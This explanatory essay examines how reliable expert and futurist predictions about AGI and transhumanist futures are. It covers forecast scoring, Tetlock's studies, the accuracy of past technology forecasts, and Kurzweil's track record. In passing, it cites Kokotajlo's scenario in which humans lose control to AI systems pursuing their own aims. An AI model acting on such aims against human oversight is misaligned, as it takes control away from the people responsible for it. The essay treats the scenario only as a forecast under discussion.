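# How reliable are expert predictions about transformative AI and transhumanist futures, and how much weight should they carry?

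## What counts as an expert prediction, and what is a meta-opinion?

Predictions about artificial intelligence are about as old as the field. In 1950, Alan Turing predicted when machines would be able to hold a conversation. Since then, researchers, philosophers, company heads and journalists have published hundreds of claims about when machines will match people, what will follow, and whether it can happen. Futurists have made similar forecasts about human bodies and lifespans. The forecasts disagree widely, and most readers cannot check them.

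In 2026, two men who have spent their careers on AI disagreed about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, would arrive. In February the AI researcher Andrew Ng said it was decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. In October Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said it could arrive within two to three years, as Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

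Differing definitions of AGI don't explain much of the disagreement between Ng and Hassabis. Ng defined it as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Hassabis's definition is at least as demanding. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him requiring every human cognitive capability, up to the creativity of an Einstein or a Mozart, as well as an athlete's control of the body. Yet Hassabis gives the earlier date, so the two really do disagree about the world. Many other disputes do come down to wording, so it helps to define the terms first.

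### The basic terms

Almost everyone who uses the term AGI adjusts its definition. Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that, by some older definitions, AGI arrived several years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig that language models at the time already qualified because they could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. Joscha Bach, whom Musser also interviewed, thinks today's systems still fall short because a truly intelligent machine should not have to train on the whole internet to learn. Some computer scientists avoid the term as undefined and unmeasurable, according to Fortune (2026), which also reported that Google DeepMind researchers had just proposed a way to measure it. Some survey researchers ask instead about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do most human professions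 at least as well as a typical person.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, so excelling in one field is not enough. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, said that AI systems were already superintelligent in mathematics in many ways but still lacked some common sense. He predicted that full superintelligence was a year to 18 months away. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, which reported his remarks, adds that there is no agreed threshold for superintelligence or AGI.

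Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky set out the idea at length in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He wanted a term defined by AI's consequences, regardless of whether a machine resembles a human mind, and he listed three ways to qualify. AI systems might be able to do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives a transition on that scale. They might be able to do the jobs that made up most full-time employment, or over half of world wages, in 2016, at a similar cost to human workers. Or an AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons might drive the transition itself. A system could therefore be transformative while lacking many human abilities. People also use the word for much smaller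 changes, and Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* was written largely to distinguish Karnofsky's sense from talk of a "4th industrial revolution".

The singularity is a predicted point after which self-accelerating technological progress makes the future unlike anything before it. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil describes a narrower version called the "software-only singularity". In his account, computing power stays fixed, and real-world data roughly so. Better AI systems use these resources more efficiently for AI research, which produces still better systems, and the cycle repeats. If it runs long enough before it stops, about ten years of progress might happen in six months.

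In transhumanist futures, technology greatly extends human life or abilities, for example by halting ageing, uploading minds to computers or merging brains with them. Some forecasts of these futures depend on a singularity, and others do not.

### Opinions about the world and opinions about opinions

An expert opinion is a first-order judgement about the world by someone with relevant knowledge, such as the judgement that human-level AI will arrive by 2050. The expert may support it with a model or a trend, but some part of the argument usually rests on judgement alone. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, give the example of someone who holds that AI will arrive once computers reach a certain level of power, and who uses Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing, to work out the date. Anyone can check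 the growth curve, but the listener has to trust the expert that this level of power is enough for AI, and the prediction depends on that assumption. Famous people do not necessarily have relevant knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues warn that chief executives, historians and physicists speaking outside their own subject are generally no more accurate about AI than anyone else.

A meta-opinion is an opinion about opinions. It is not a standard technical term; here it covers three things that people easily run together.

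One kind of meta-opinion is a belief about what experts think. Such beliefs can be wrong even when the expert is present. Patel opened his conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, by saying that Kokotajlo believed AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo immediately replied that he did not think this was probable. He thought humans would probably lose control to AI systems with their own aims unless AI companies slowed down substantially.

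Another kind of meta-opinion is a judgement of how reliable experts are. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and arrived at a rule of thumb that when the head of an AI company says something will happen in six months, it is likely to take six to 18. The rule adjusts other people's predictions about AI without adding a new one, and its usefulness depends on whether the next 18 months resemble the 18 Todd studied.

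The third is a meta-prediction, a forecast of what other people will answer. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis spoke of AGI in five to ten years in December 2025, in about 2030 in May 2026, and in 2028 or 2029 in October. (Other outlets give different earlier figures, and Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) calls the exact trajectory disputed.) A listener might predict that his next date will be earlier still. That could prove correct even if AGI is fifty years away, because it is a prediction about what Hassabis will say. What he says also depends on more than when he expects AGI, since he acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

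Each of these needs different evidence. We can find out what an expert thinks by asking them, but we need a track record to judge their reliability. We can check a meta-prediction against the next interview or survey. None of this evidence directly shows when AGI will arrive, though a good judgement of an expert's reliability can change how far we should move our own estimate towards the date they give.

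### Four types of prediction

Armstrong and colleagues count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and they sort such statements into four types.

- Timelines and outcomes put a date on a milestone. Their examples include the claim that an AI will pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, by 2000.
- Scenarios are conditional. The economist Robin Hanson claimed that if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow.
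- Plans are claims that a particular course of action will work, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer.
- Issues and metastatements concern obstacles to AI, or AI as a whole. The physicist David Deutsch's claim that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology belongs here.

Despite the name, a metastatement is not a meta-opinion. Deutsch was talking about machines and knowledge, and nobody else's beliefs come into it.

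Whether anyone can score a prediction depends on its type. A timeline with a clear milestone is easy to check once the date arrives. A scenario can't be tested until its condition is met. This is another reason Kokotajlo's correction of Patel matters. Patel had attributed a timeline to him, and Kokotajlo replaced it with a scenario, so he will not have been wrong if the companies slow down and people keep control. A plan can't be refuted if nobody tries it, and if someone tries it and fails, its defenders can blame the execution. Building something would refute the claim that it is impossible, but no amount of waiting can prove that claim.

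Vagueness is a problem within each type. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) contrast two predictions. They think the futurist Ray Kurzweil's claim that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 needs no rewording, but another author predicts an "Omega point" in 2040, and readers have to study that author's paper to find out what would count as one. Sometimes a critic can extract a testable claim from an untestable one. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a true statement about itself that a formal system cannot prove. His argument puts no limit on what a machine might do, but the intuition behind it suggests a weaker claim that people could test, that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. The weaker claim is more likely to be true, but it rules out much less.

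AGI forecasts are often hard to judge as right or wrong, even when they give a date. OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with the release of its model Astra on 3 September 2026. If one person had forecast AGI by the end of 2026 and another had forecast that it would take longer, both could claim to be right under the definitions in Musser's article. Forecasters deal with this by agreeing beforehand on a resolution rule, which sets out how the question will be settled, but few of the experts who give dates in interviews offer one.

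### Scoring a forecast

Where a question does have a clear answer, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 10% and 25%, and the event happens. The first scores (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81 and the second (1 − 0.25)² = 0.5625. The second did better on this question, since a lower score is better, but one result can't show who is the better forecaster.

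Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 10% should occur. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single outcome can't establish it. A calibrated person who says 10% will seem wrong about one time in ten, and this may have been one of those times. If the same two people gave the same two answers for ten such events and exactly one happened, the person who said 10% would be better calibrated on that set.

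| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average over ten events, one of which happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1125 |

Now the first forecaster is ahead, even though the second gave the one event that happened two and a half times the probability that the first did. That outcome is still mild evidence for the second forecaster's number on that question.

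Calibration alone isn't enough either. If one in ten events happens, a forecaster who gives every event a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't identified which ones to expect. The Brier score also rewards telling those events apart from the rest. A forecaster who correctly assigned 100% or 0% to every event would score 0, while one who always said 10% would score 0.09.

AGI forecasts are hard to score this way. "Two to three years", for example, comes with no probability. Erdil and Kokotajlo do give probabilities for an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. By Patel's summary, Erdil's is around 20% and Kokotajlo's is more than 50%. If we take Kokotajlo's as exactly 50%, he would score 0.25 either way, while Erdil would score 0.64 if it happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. But a score on one question could reflect luck, and the arrival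 of superintelligence won't be repeated to average that out. A track record has to come from smaller claims about earlier developments, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend assessing wherever an expert has made them. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT), for instance, collected both short-range and long-range forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record on short-range questions.

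### The outside view and the survey median

An outside view is a forecast based on how similar cases turned out, rather than on the details of the case at hand, so a reader who can't judge those details can still use one. Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that this method improves accuracy in at least some domains. But the forecast depends largely on which cases are counted as similar. One could group AI with transistor counts, hard drives and network capacity, which have all grown exponentially, and expect AI to do the same. Karnofsky instead grouped it with the great transitions of history. He counted two in roughly the last 10,000 years, one of them within the past 300, and concluded only that it would be a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented. Armstrong and colleagues point out that people who use the method rarely justify their grouping beyond a general resemblance.

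The other common shortcut is to use a survey's median, the answer with half the responses below it and half above. A few people who answer "the year 3000" or "never" can't move the median much, but it doesn't show how closely the respondents agree. Five experts who answer 2028, 2029, 2045, 2090 and "never" have a median of 2045, and so could five who all answer within a year of 2045.

The headline year in an expert survey is often a median of personal medians. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, meaning he thinks it about as likely to come before then as after, yet he also gives a 10–20% chance to a software-only singularity within three years. A respondent whose median is near a survey's headline year may likewise see a real chance of AI much sooner or much later. In a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which Karnofsky considered the most useful one available when he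 wrote, the median year for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2024, and the mean was 2034.

A median gives decent evidence of what the respondents thought at the time, given how the question was worded. Repeated surveys such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025, can also track how the answers change. Using those answers to predict what will happen also requires judging how reliable the respondents are, and Karnofsky had serious doubts about that. He suspected that most respondents were answering off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts, and that people who agree to answer such questions may be unusually enthusiastic about AI. He also saw a problem with averaging: if only a few approaches could lead to transformative AI, the people working on them may know something the rest of the field doesn't,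 but a survey average weights all answers equally.

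## When do experts predict well, and when do they fail?

Karnofsky's doubts about the people who answer AI surveys raise the more general question of how well experts predict anything. In the best-known attempt to measure this, the political scientist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from experts between 1984 and 2003, compared them with what happened, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

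### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock recruited 284 experts, including government officials, professors and journalists. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, describes a typical question. Experts rated the likelihood of three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, on a scale from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. PanAm Post's *Why Experts Almost Always Get It Wrong* (2019) puts the number of predictions at roughly 28,000, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts it at more than 82,000. Three ratings for each of 28,000 predictions would make 84,000, so the larger figure may count every rating.

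The experts Philip Tetlock studied did only slightly better than random guessing, according to PanAm Post. They struggled to beat the simple prediction that things would keep changing at their usual rate, and specialists struggled to beat people from other fields. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that formal statistical models beat everyone. Tetlock named overconfidence as the major finding in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

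Statistical models do so well partly because they are consistent. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes an experiment in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality test profiles. He then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements and tested it on new cases. The model was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used no information that the clinician lacked, but it always gave the same answer for the same profile. Building such a model requires a large set of similar cases, though, and no such set exists for the arrival of AGI.

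Tetlock also found that the experts' accuracy depended on how they thought. He borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin: hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes forecast better. According to CXO Advisory, an investment research site that summarised the book, this was true over both short and long horizons, and the hedgehogs did particularly badly on long-range forecasts in their own field. Even the best foxes were much less accurate than the statistical models.

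It now looks too strong to conclude, as Kahneman and Klein did from Tetlock's results, that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history is too complex. Tetlock had also asked a few people to look 25 years ahead, and *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored their answers after the last came due in 2022. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group had also answered questions about changes to national borders.

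On nuclear weapons, the specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.034 and the others 0.057 (lower is better). The specialists also beat a rule that gave every country the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known at the time. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference small enough to be chance. So expertise helped with one slow-moving political question but not with another. The evidence is thin, since only three countries in the sample (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status, and Tetlock and colleagues list small samples and rushed answers among the study's flaws.

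None of this is much evidence about how well engineers and scientists predict, because Tetlock's questions concerned political and economic events. Some scientists predict extremely well in their own fields. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) gives the examples of the Higgs boson's existence, the outcomes of chemical reactions and astronomical events. But those predictions rest on well-tested theories, and AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting when someone will build AGI. To see whether Tetlock's results apply to them, we have to look at the prediction task.

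### What makes a task predictable

The psychologist James Shanteau listed professions in which experts do well and professions in which they do badly. Kahneman and Klein report that the first list included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, and the second included stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some parts of their work and not others. An auditor may judge accounts receivable well but be poor at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions.

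Armstrong and colleagues reproduce the ten task features that Shanteau linked to good performance. The table below applies each feature to forecasting next year's chip density (how many transistors fit into a given area) and the date of AGI.

| Feature that favours good judgement | Next year's chip density | Date of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The subject stays the same | It changes, but along a steady trend | Methods, funding and goals all change |
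| The judgement is about things, not behaviour | Mostly things, though company plans matter | Depends heavily on researchers, investors and governments |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Yes, a number of transistors per unit of area | No, definitions differ |
| The problem is fairly predictable | Yes, with decades of past data | There is no earlier case |
| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |
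| The task repeats | Every year | It happens once |
| Feedback is available | Within about a year | Possibly not for decades |
| Objective analysis is possible | Yes, by measurement | Only for parts of the argument |
| The problem breaks into parts | Yes, into manufacturing steps | Partly, but nobody has a full list of the parts |
| Decision aids are common | Yes, such as trend models | Some models exist, but nobody has tested one on the arrival of AGI |

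Predicting chip density rates well on nearly every row of the table. Armstrong and colleagues found only one clear advantage in predicting AGI dates, that people expect and allow errors. They considered the lack of feedback especially damaging, because expert performance drops sharply when feedback is missing or slow. Someone who forecasts chip density every year soon learns whether they tend to be too optimistic, but someone who says in 2026 that AGI will come in 2045 may wait 19 years for feedback on that one prediction.

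AI Impacts agreed that AI shares several features with badly predicted fields but had not investigated how much each one lowers accuracy. It concluded that AI forecasts were less reliable than many other kinds but could still be fairly informative, particularly in aggregate. Armstrong and colleagues recommend changing the forecaster's task, either by breaking the problem down as far as possible or by asking experts to design a simple model and using its output instead of their overall impression. An AI researcher who forecasts next year's test results, for example, will get feedback on that part of the argument but not on the step from those results to AGI.

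Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them. They describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first explain how they knew, but researchers who asked them about particular cases identified the cues, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. The infection produced early signs, and the nurses had seen many sick infants. A stock trader has plenty of practice but probably lacks valid cues, because share prices already reflect any useful public information.

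The first condition, regularity, can hold even when outcomes are uncertain. Poker meets it because good players can learn which bets are favourable, even though they lose some of them.

A gut feeling about the date of AGI fails the second condition, since nobody has watched AGI arrive, and it may fail the first as well. We can't judge such a feeling by how confident the expert is. Kahneman and Klein point out that skilled intuitions feel no different from unskilled ones, and that people can be very confident on the basis of flimsy evidence that happens to be consistent. Their conditions apply to intuition, though, and a forecast built from explicit steps can be checked step by step. An AI researcher may therefore deserve a lot of trust about why a training run failed but much less about when machines will match people.

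### Grind and insight

Chip density is also easier to forecast because raising it depends more on "grind" than on "insight". Armstrong and colleagues use "grind" for problems where people can be confident that enough work and resources will reach the goal, and "insight" for problems that need a new and unexpected idea. They treat the difference as one of degree.

People can often forecast progress quite well when it depends on a large amount of routine work. Project managers are fairly good at estimating how long a project will take, as long as they aren't directly involved in it. Moore's law is the extreme case, since it sums up the work of many engineers in many fields. If one team is late and another is early, the errors partly cancel out, and the total grows at a fairly steady rate. Errors don't average out this way when everything depends on one idea. Armstrong and colleagues compare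 this with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians have studied intensively without proving. We couldn't predict when it will be proved by counting the mathematicians who work on it or the hours they spend.

Experts disagree about whether AGI needs a new insight or only steady work. Most forecasts that derive its date from Moore's law assume that steady work will be enough once computers are sufficiently powerful, while Deutsch claims that AI needs a new understanding of epistemology. Armstrong and colleagues don't settle the question, but they think forecasters who assume steady work is enough have to argue for it, and they found few who had done so convincingly. One exception was work on whole brain emulation, which divides the task of scanning and simulating a human brain into technical steps.

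Uncertainty about whether AGI requires a new idea affects how wide a forecast should be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that more computing power and engineering will produce AGI, and a 40% chance that it needs an idea nobody has had. They might reasonably put most of the 60% within a couple of decades, but would have to spread the other 40% over a very long period. Better data on computing power would narrow only the part of the forecast covered by the 60%.

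### How technology forecasts have turned out

Researchers have also counted how many old technology forecasts came true. Their results range from 14% to 76%, mostly because they collected different forecasts and scored them differently.

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) examined 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had described in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Eight judges rated each forecast on a five-point scale and found about 45% accurate, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016). The business use of computers was one of the best forecasts, and human hibernation was one of the worst. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the predictions. Muehlhauser hesitated over what they meant but took this as extreme overconfidence.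 However, the list comes from a single book, and many of its entries are vague.

Dates are harder to get right. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods or had shorter horizons. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those looking 11 years or more ahead. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. They excluded horizons above 20 years as outliers, so their results don't cover the longest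 forecasts.

Kott and Perconti themselves got a much more favourable result. They took 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions and could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76, where 1 means entirely true.

| Study | Sample | Years ahead | What counted as success | Result |
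|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations from one book | 33 | Good average rating from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technology forecasts | 1–10 | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technology forecasts | 11 or more | Event within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technology statements | 20–30 | Tested prototype, on sale or in trial use by 2020 | 0.76 on average |

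It would be odd if people could forecast 25 years ahead twice as well as five, and the scoring rules explain at least part of the gap. Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a weapon for 2020 and it appeared in 2003. Kott and Perconti would count that as a success because the weapon existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because their rule required the weapon to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027. Their rule is also strict about short horizons, since a two-year forecast can miss by only about seven months. The military figure is therefore more relevant to whether a technology will exist by a certain date, and the 14% figure to when it will arrive.

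The military sample also probably overstates the forecasters' accuracy. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to assess and turned "it is possible that" into plain assertions. They didn't count technologies that appeared but that nobody in the sample had predicted, which they call a profound limitation. On the other hand, some predictions they counted as failures could still have come true after their paper came out in 2018.

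Despite these differences, both samples show that people forecast information technology better than other technology. Albright found that about 80% of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti's averages were 0.87 for sensing, cyber and command systems and 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. Albright suggested that computing's rising capability and falling cost were already visible in 1967. That would fit the idea that grind is easier to forecast, but Kott and Perconti consider the reasons far from obvious. AGI forecasts should not be given an 80% hit rate just because AGI would run on computers. Predicting that businesses would use more computers meant extending a trend, while AGI may also need something that no trend measures.

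Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, compiled two larger collections of old forecasts. She prepared the first for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2012. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that quantitative trend methods predicted timing better than expert opinion did. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned the second, published in 2018, to study long-range forecasts, but was disappointed with it. Mullins had treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a given year, which led to strange verdicts on forecasts that meant something else. Muehlhauser, who worked on the project for Open Philanthropy, advised against drawing major conclusions from it, though he thought others could rescore the collection.

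His wider review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), found similar problems almost everywhere. One forecast from 1964 was that "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" would exist by 2000, and it is unclear whether a program that beats people at chess would count. Few forecasters said how confident they were, and hardly any study compared their forecasts with a simple baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether a high hit rate came from skill or from easy questions.

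Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments avoid most of these faults, but most of their questions closed within six months. According to unpublished results that Muehlhauser describes, ordinary participants forecasting about a year ahead were roughly no better than chance at picking the right side of a yes-or-no question. Superforecasters did substantially better, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Muehlhauser thought this was compatible with their accuracy falling fairly slowly over longer periods, but the tournaments had no questions long enough to test it.

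## How accurate have futurists been about technology and human enhancement?

Many of the dates in futurists' long-range forecasts have now passed. The best-documented case is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and computer engineer whose 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. By his own count, 86% of his predictions for 2009 were right. Dan Luu, a software engineer who graded a different list of Kurzweil's predictions in 2022, put his accuracy at 7%.

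### Kurzweil's scores

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He thinks the cost and capacity of information technology improve exponentially because engineers use each generation of technology to build the next. When one method reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, researchers find another.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", for a total of 86%. He called 17 partially correct and three wrong. Another of his counts was higher, at 102 of 108, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. The New Atlantis noted that Alex Knapp of Forbes also checked the predictions for 2009 and found most of them wrong.

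To get a more independent score, Stuart Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who made 531 assessments. *Assessing Kurzweil* gives their results, along with those of a harsher second group from the volunteering site Youtopia. In 2020, 34 more volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019.

| Grader | Predictions | Right | Wrong | Other |
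|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 78% entirely, 8% essentially | 2% | 12% partially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 27% true, 15% weakly true | 32% false, 14% weakly false | 11% unclassifiable |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 for 2009 | 30% true or weakly true | 57% false or weakly false | About 13% unclassifiable |
| 34 later volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 12% true, 12% weakly true | Just over half false, 15% weakly false | About 10% unclassifiable |
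| Luu | 59 for dates from 1985 to 2019 | 7% | 93% | Left out of the count |

Much of the gap between Kurzweil's ratings and the volunteers' comes from how they read his wording. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct partly because people carried iPods in their pockets. His evidence included a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct by counting phones, cameras and music players. That reading is more defensible, since the original passage described devices that would make phone calls and give directions. *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details* reproduces the volunteers' instructions, which were stricter. They had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood and could have used to plan ahead, and they couldn't give Kurzweil the benefit of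 the doubt when he was vague.

Kurzweil's leniency about dates explains less of the gap, because the volunteers were lenient too. He counted a prediction as essentially correct if it was likely to come true within a few years. For example, he had expected a top supercomputer to reach 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and IBM was due to switch on a machine that fast in 2012. The volunteers accepted anything that was true by 2011.

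Luu gave predictions no extra time to come true and failed any that were partly false. Kurzweil had said that people in 2009 would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu accepted only the book-sized computers, so the whole prediction failed. He also rejected the claim that massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019, because both parts had to be true. Neural networks were in wide use by then, which few people would have expected in 1999. This rule heavily penalises detailed predictions. If a prediction has four independent parts, each 70% likely, the chance that all four come true is only 24%.

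Luu also left out predictions he considered meaningless, including one that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second. He agreed that it was technically true but thought it a silly way to measure performance. Kurzweil's method should do best on this kind of claim, so leaving it out probably hurt his score. On a looser count, Luu gave him seven out of 62, or 11%.

Even the number of predictions depends on how the grader divides them. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. Counting the halves as separate predictions gives a score of 50%, although the only surprising one was wrong. Many of the predictions also depend on one another, so a single mistake about virtual reality can make a whole group of them wrong.

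None of the scores in the table adjusts for difficulty, and the volunteers were told not to penalise trivial predictions. Luu did look at which predictions came true and found them mostly dull, such as the absence of a global economic collapse and the continued spread of cochlear implants. He thinks Kurzweil shouldn't get credit for boldness when the bold predictions are the ones that failed.

Luu also objects to adding up the volunteers' votes, because they skipped questions and some statements got more votes than others. He prefers to average the votes on each statement. By that method, only three of the 105 statements for 2019 round to "true". But averaging also pulls scores towards the middle of the scale, and only 32 round to "false". Skipping doesn't seem to have affected the 2019 result much, since most of the 2019 volunteers graded every statement and removing the four who didn't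 barely changed it. The 2009 statements got fewer assessments, about three each, though the volunteers worked through the statements in random order.

The nine volunteers' figures are probably the fairest guide to Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. They suggest that about 40% were at least weakly true, compared with about a quarter of his predictions for 2019. Kurzweil seems to have learned something from his trends, but he was a poor judge of his own record. *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a blog post by another futurist, calls Kurzweil's review essentially sound. It reports a similar check of its author's own forecasts, which also produced a high mark, with 66% rated correct and 22% essentially correct.

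### The 2029 date

Kurzweil's best-known forecast, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, isn't due yet. He treats passing the test as the arrival of human-level AI. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet against him, with $20,000 at stake. The money and interest will go to a foundation of the winner's choice.

Kurzweil's date looks much more plausible in 2026 than it did in 1999. Hassabis now gives 2028 or 2029 for AGI, although Ng still expects it to take decades. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego reported a test in which people chatted for five minutes with both a human and the language model GPT-4.5. When the researchers had told the model to adopt a persona, people picked it as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet is harder to win because each judge interviews each candidate for two hours. A system could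 also fool the judges and still be unable to do much of what people do at work.

In a film Kurzweil made, an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He would lose the bet in that case, but he argues that his view of the future would still have been essentially correct, because his critics expect AI to take centuries or never arrive. That is a reasonable defence of a forecast made 30 years ahead. The rule that Fye and colleagues used would allow such a forecast to be nine years early or late, but it would allow only three years for predictions made in 1999 about 2009.

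If human-level AI arrives around 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for an unusual forecast that he stuck to for decades. But one success wouldn't show that his method works for everything else he applies it to. When the later volunteers graded his predictions for 2019, his claims about virtual reality did especially badly.

### Science-fiction writers and professional futurists

Karnofsky and Luu disagree about whether futurists in general are worth listening to. Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history. The economist Tyler Cowen responded to this sort of argument by asking how well past thinkers had predicted the future, and warned against looking only at those famous for being right.

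To answer him, Karnofsky worked with Arb Research, a small consultancy, to study the track records of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein as forecasters. He chose them because they are called the "Big Three" of science fiction, and they became famous for entertaining readers. Arb searched only their nonfiction, covering about a third of it in 475 files, and hired contractors to help score the hundreds of predictions it found. It also rated each prediction's difficulty on a five-point scale, from things people already knew to things no trend suggested. Almost all the predictions were about events at least 30 years away.

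Asimov and Clarke each got about half of their predictions right, while Heinlein got closer to 35%. Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would use phone screens to see the person they were calling, study documents and read passages from books. He was much less impressed by Heinlein, whose correct predictions included that nobody would invent time travel. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, described the writers' record as neither great nor terrible, and Karnofsky called it "fine". Karnofsky argued that forecasters who spend thousands of hours on transformative AI, weigh counterarguments and state probabilities should do better than novelists making casual guesses.

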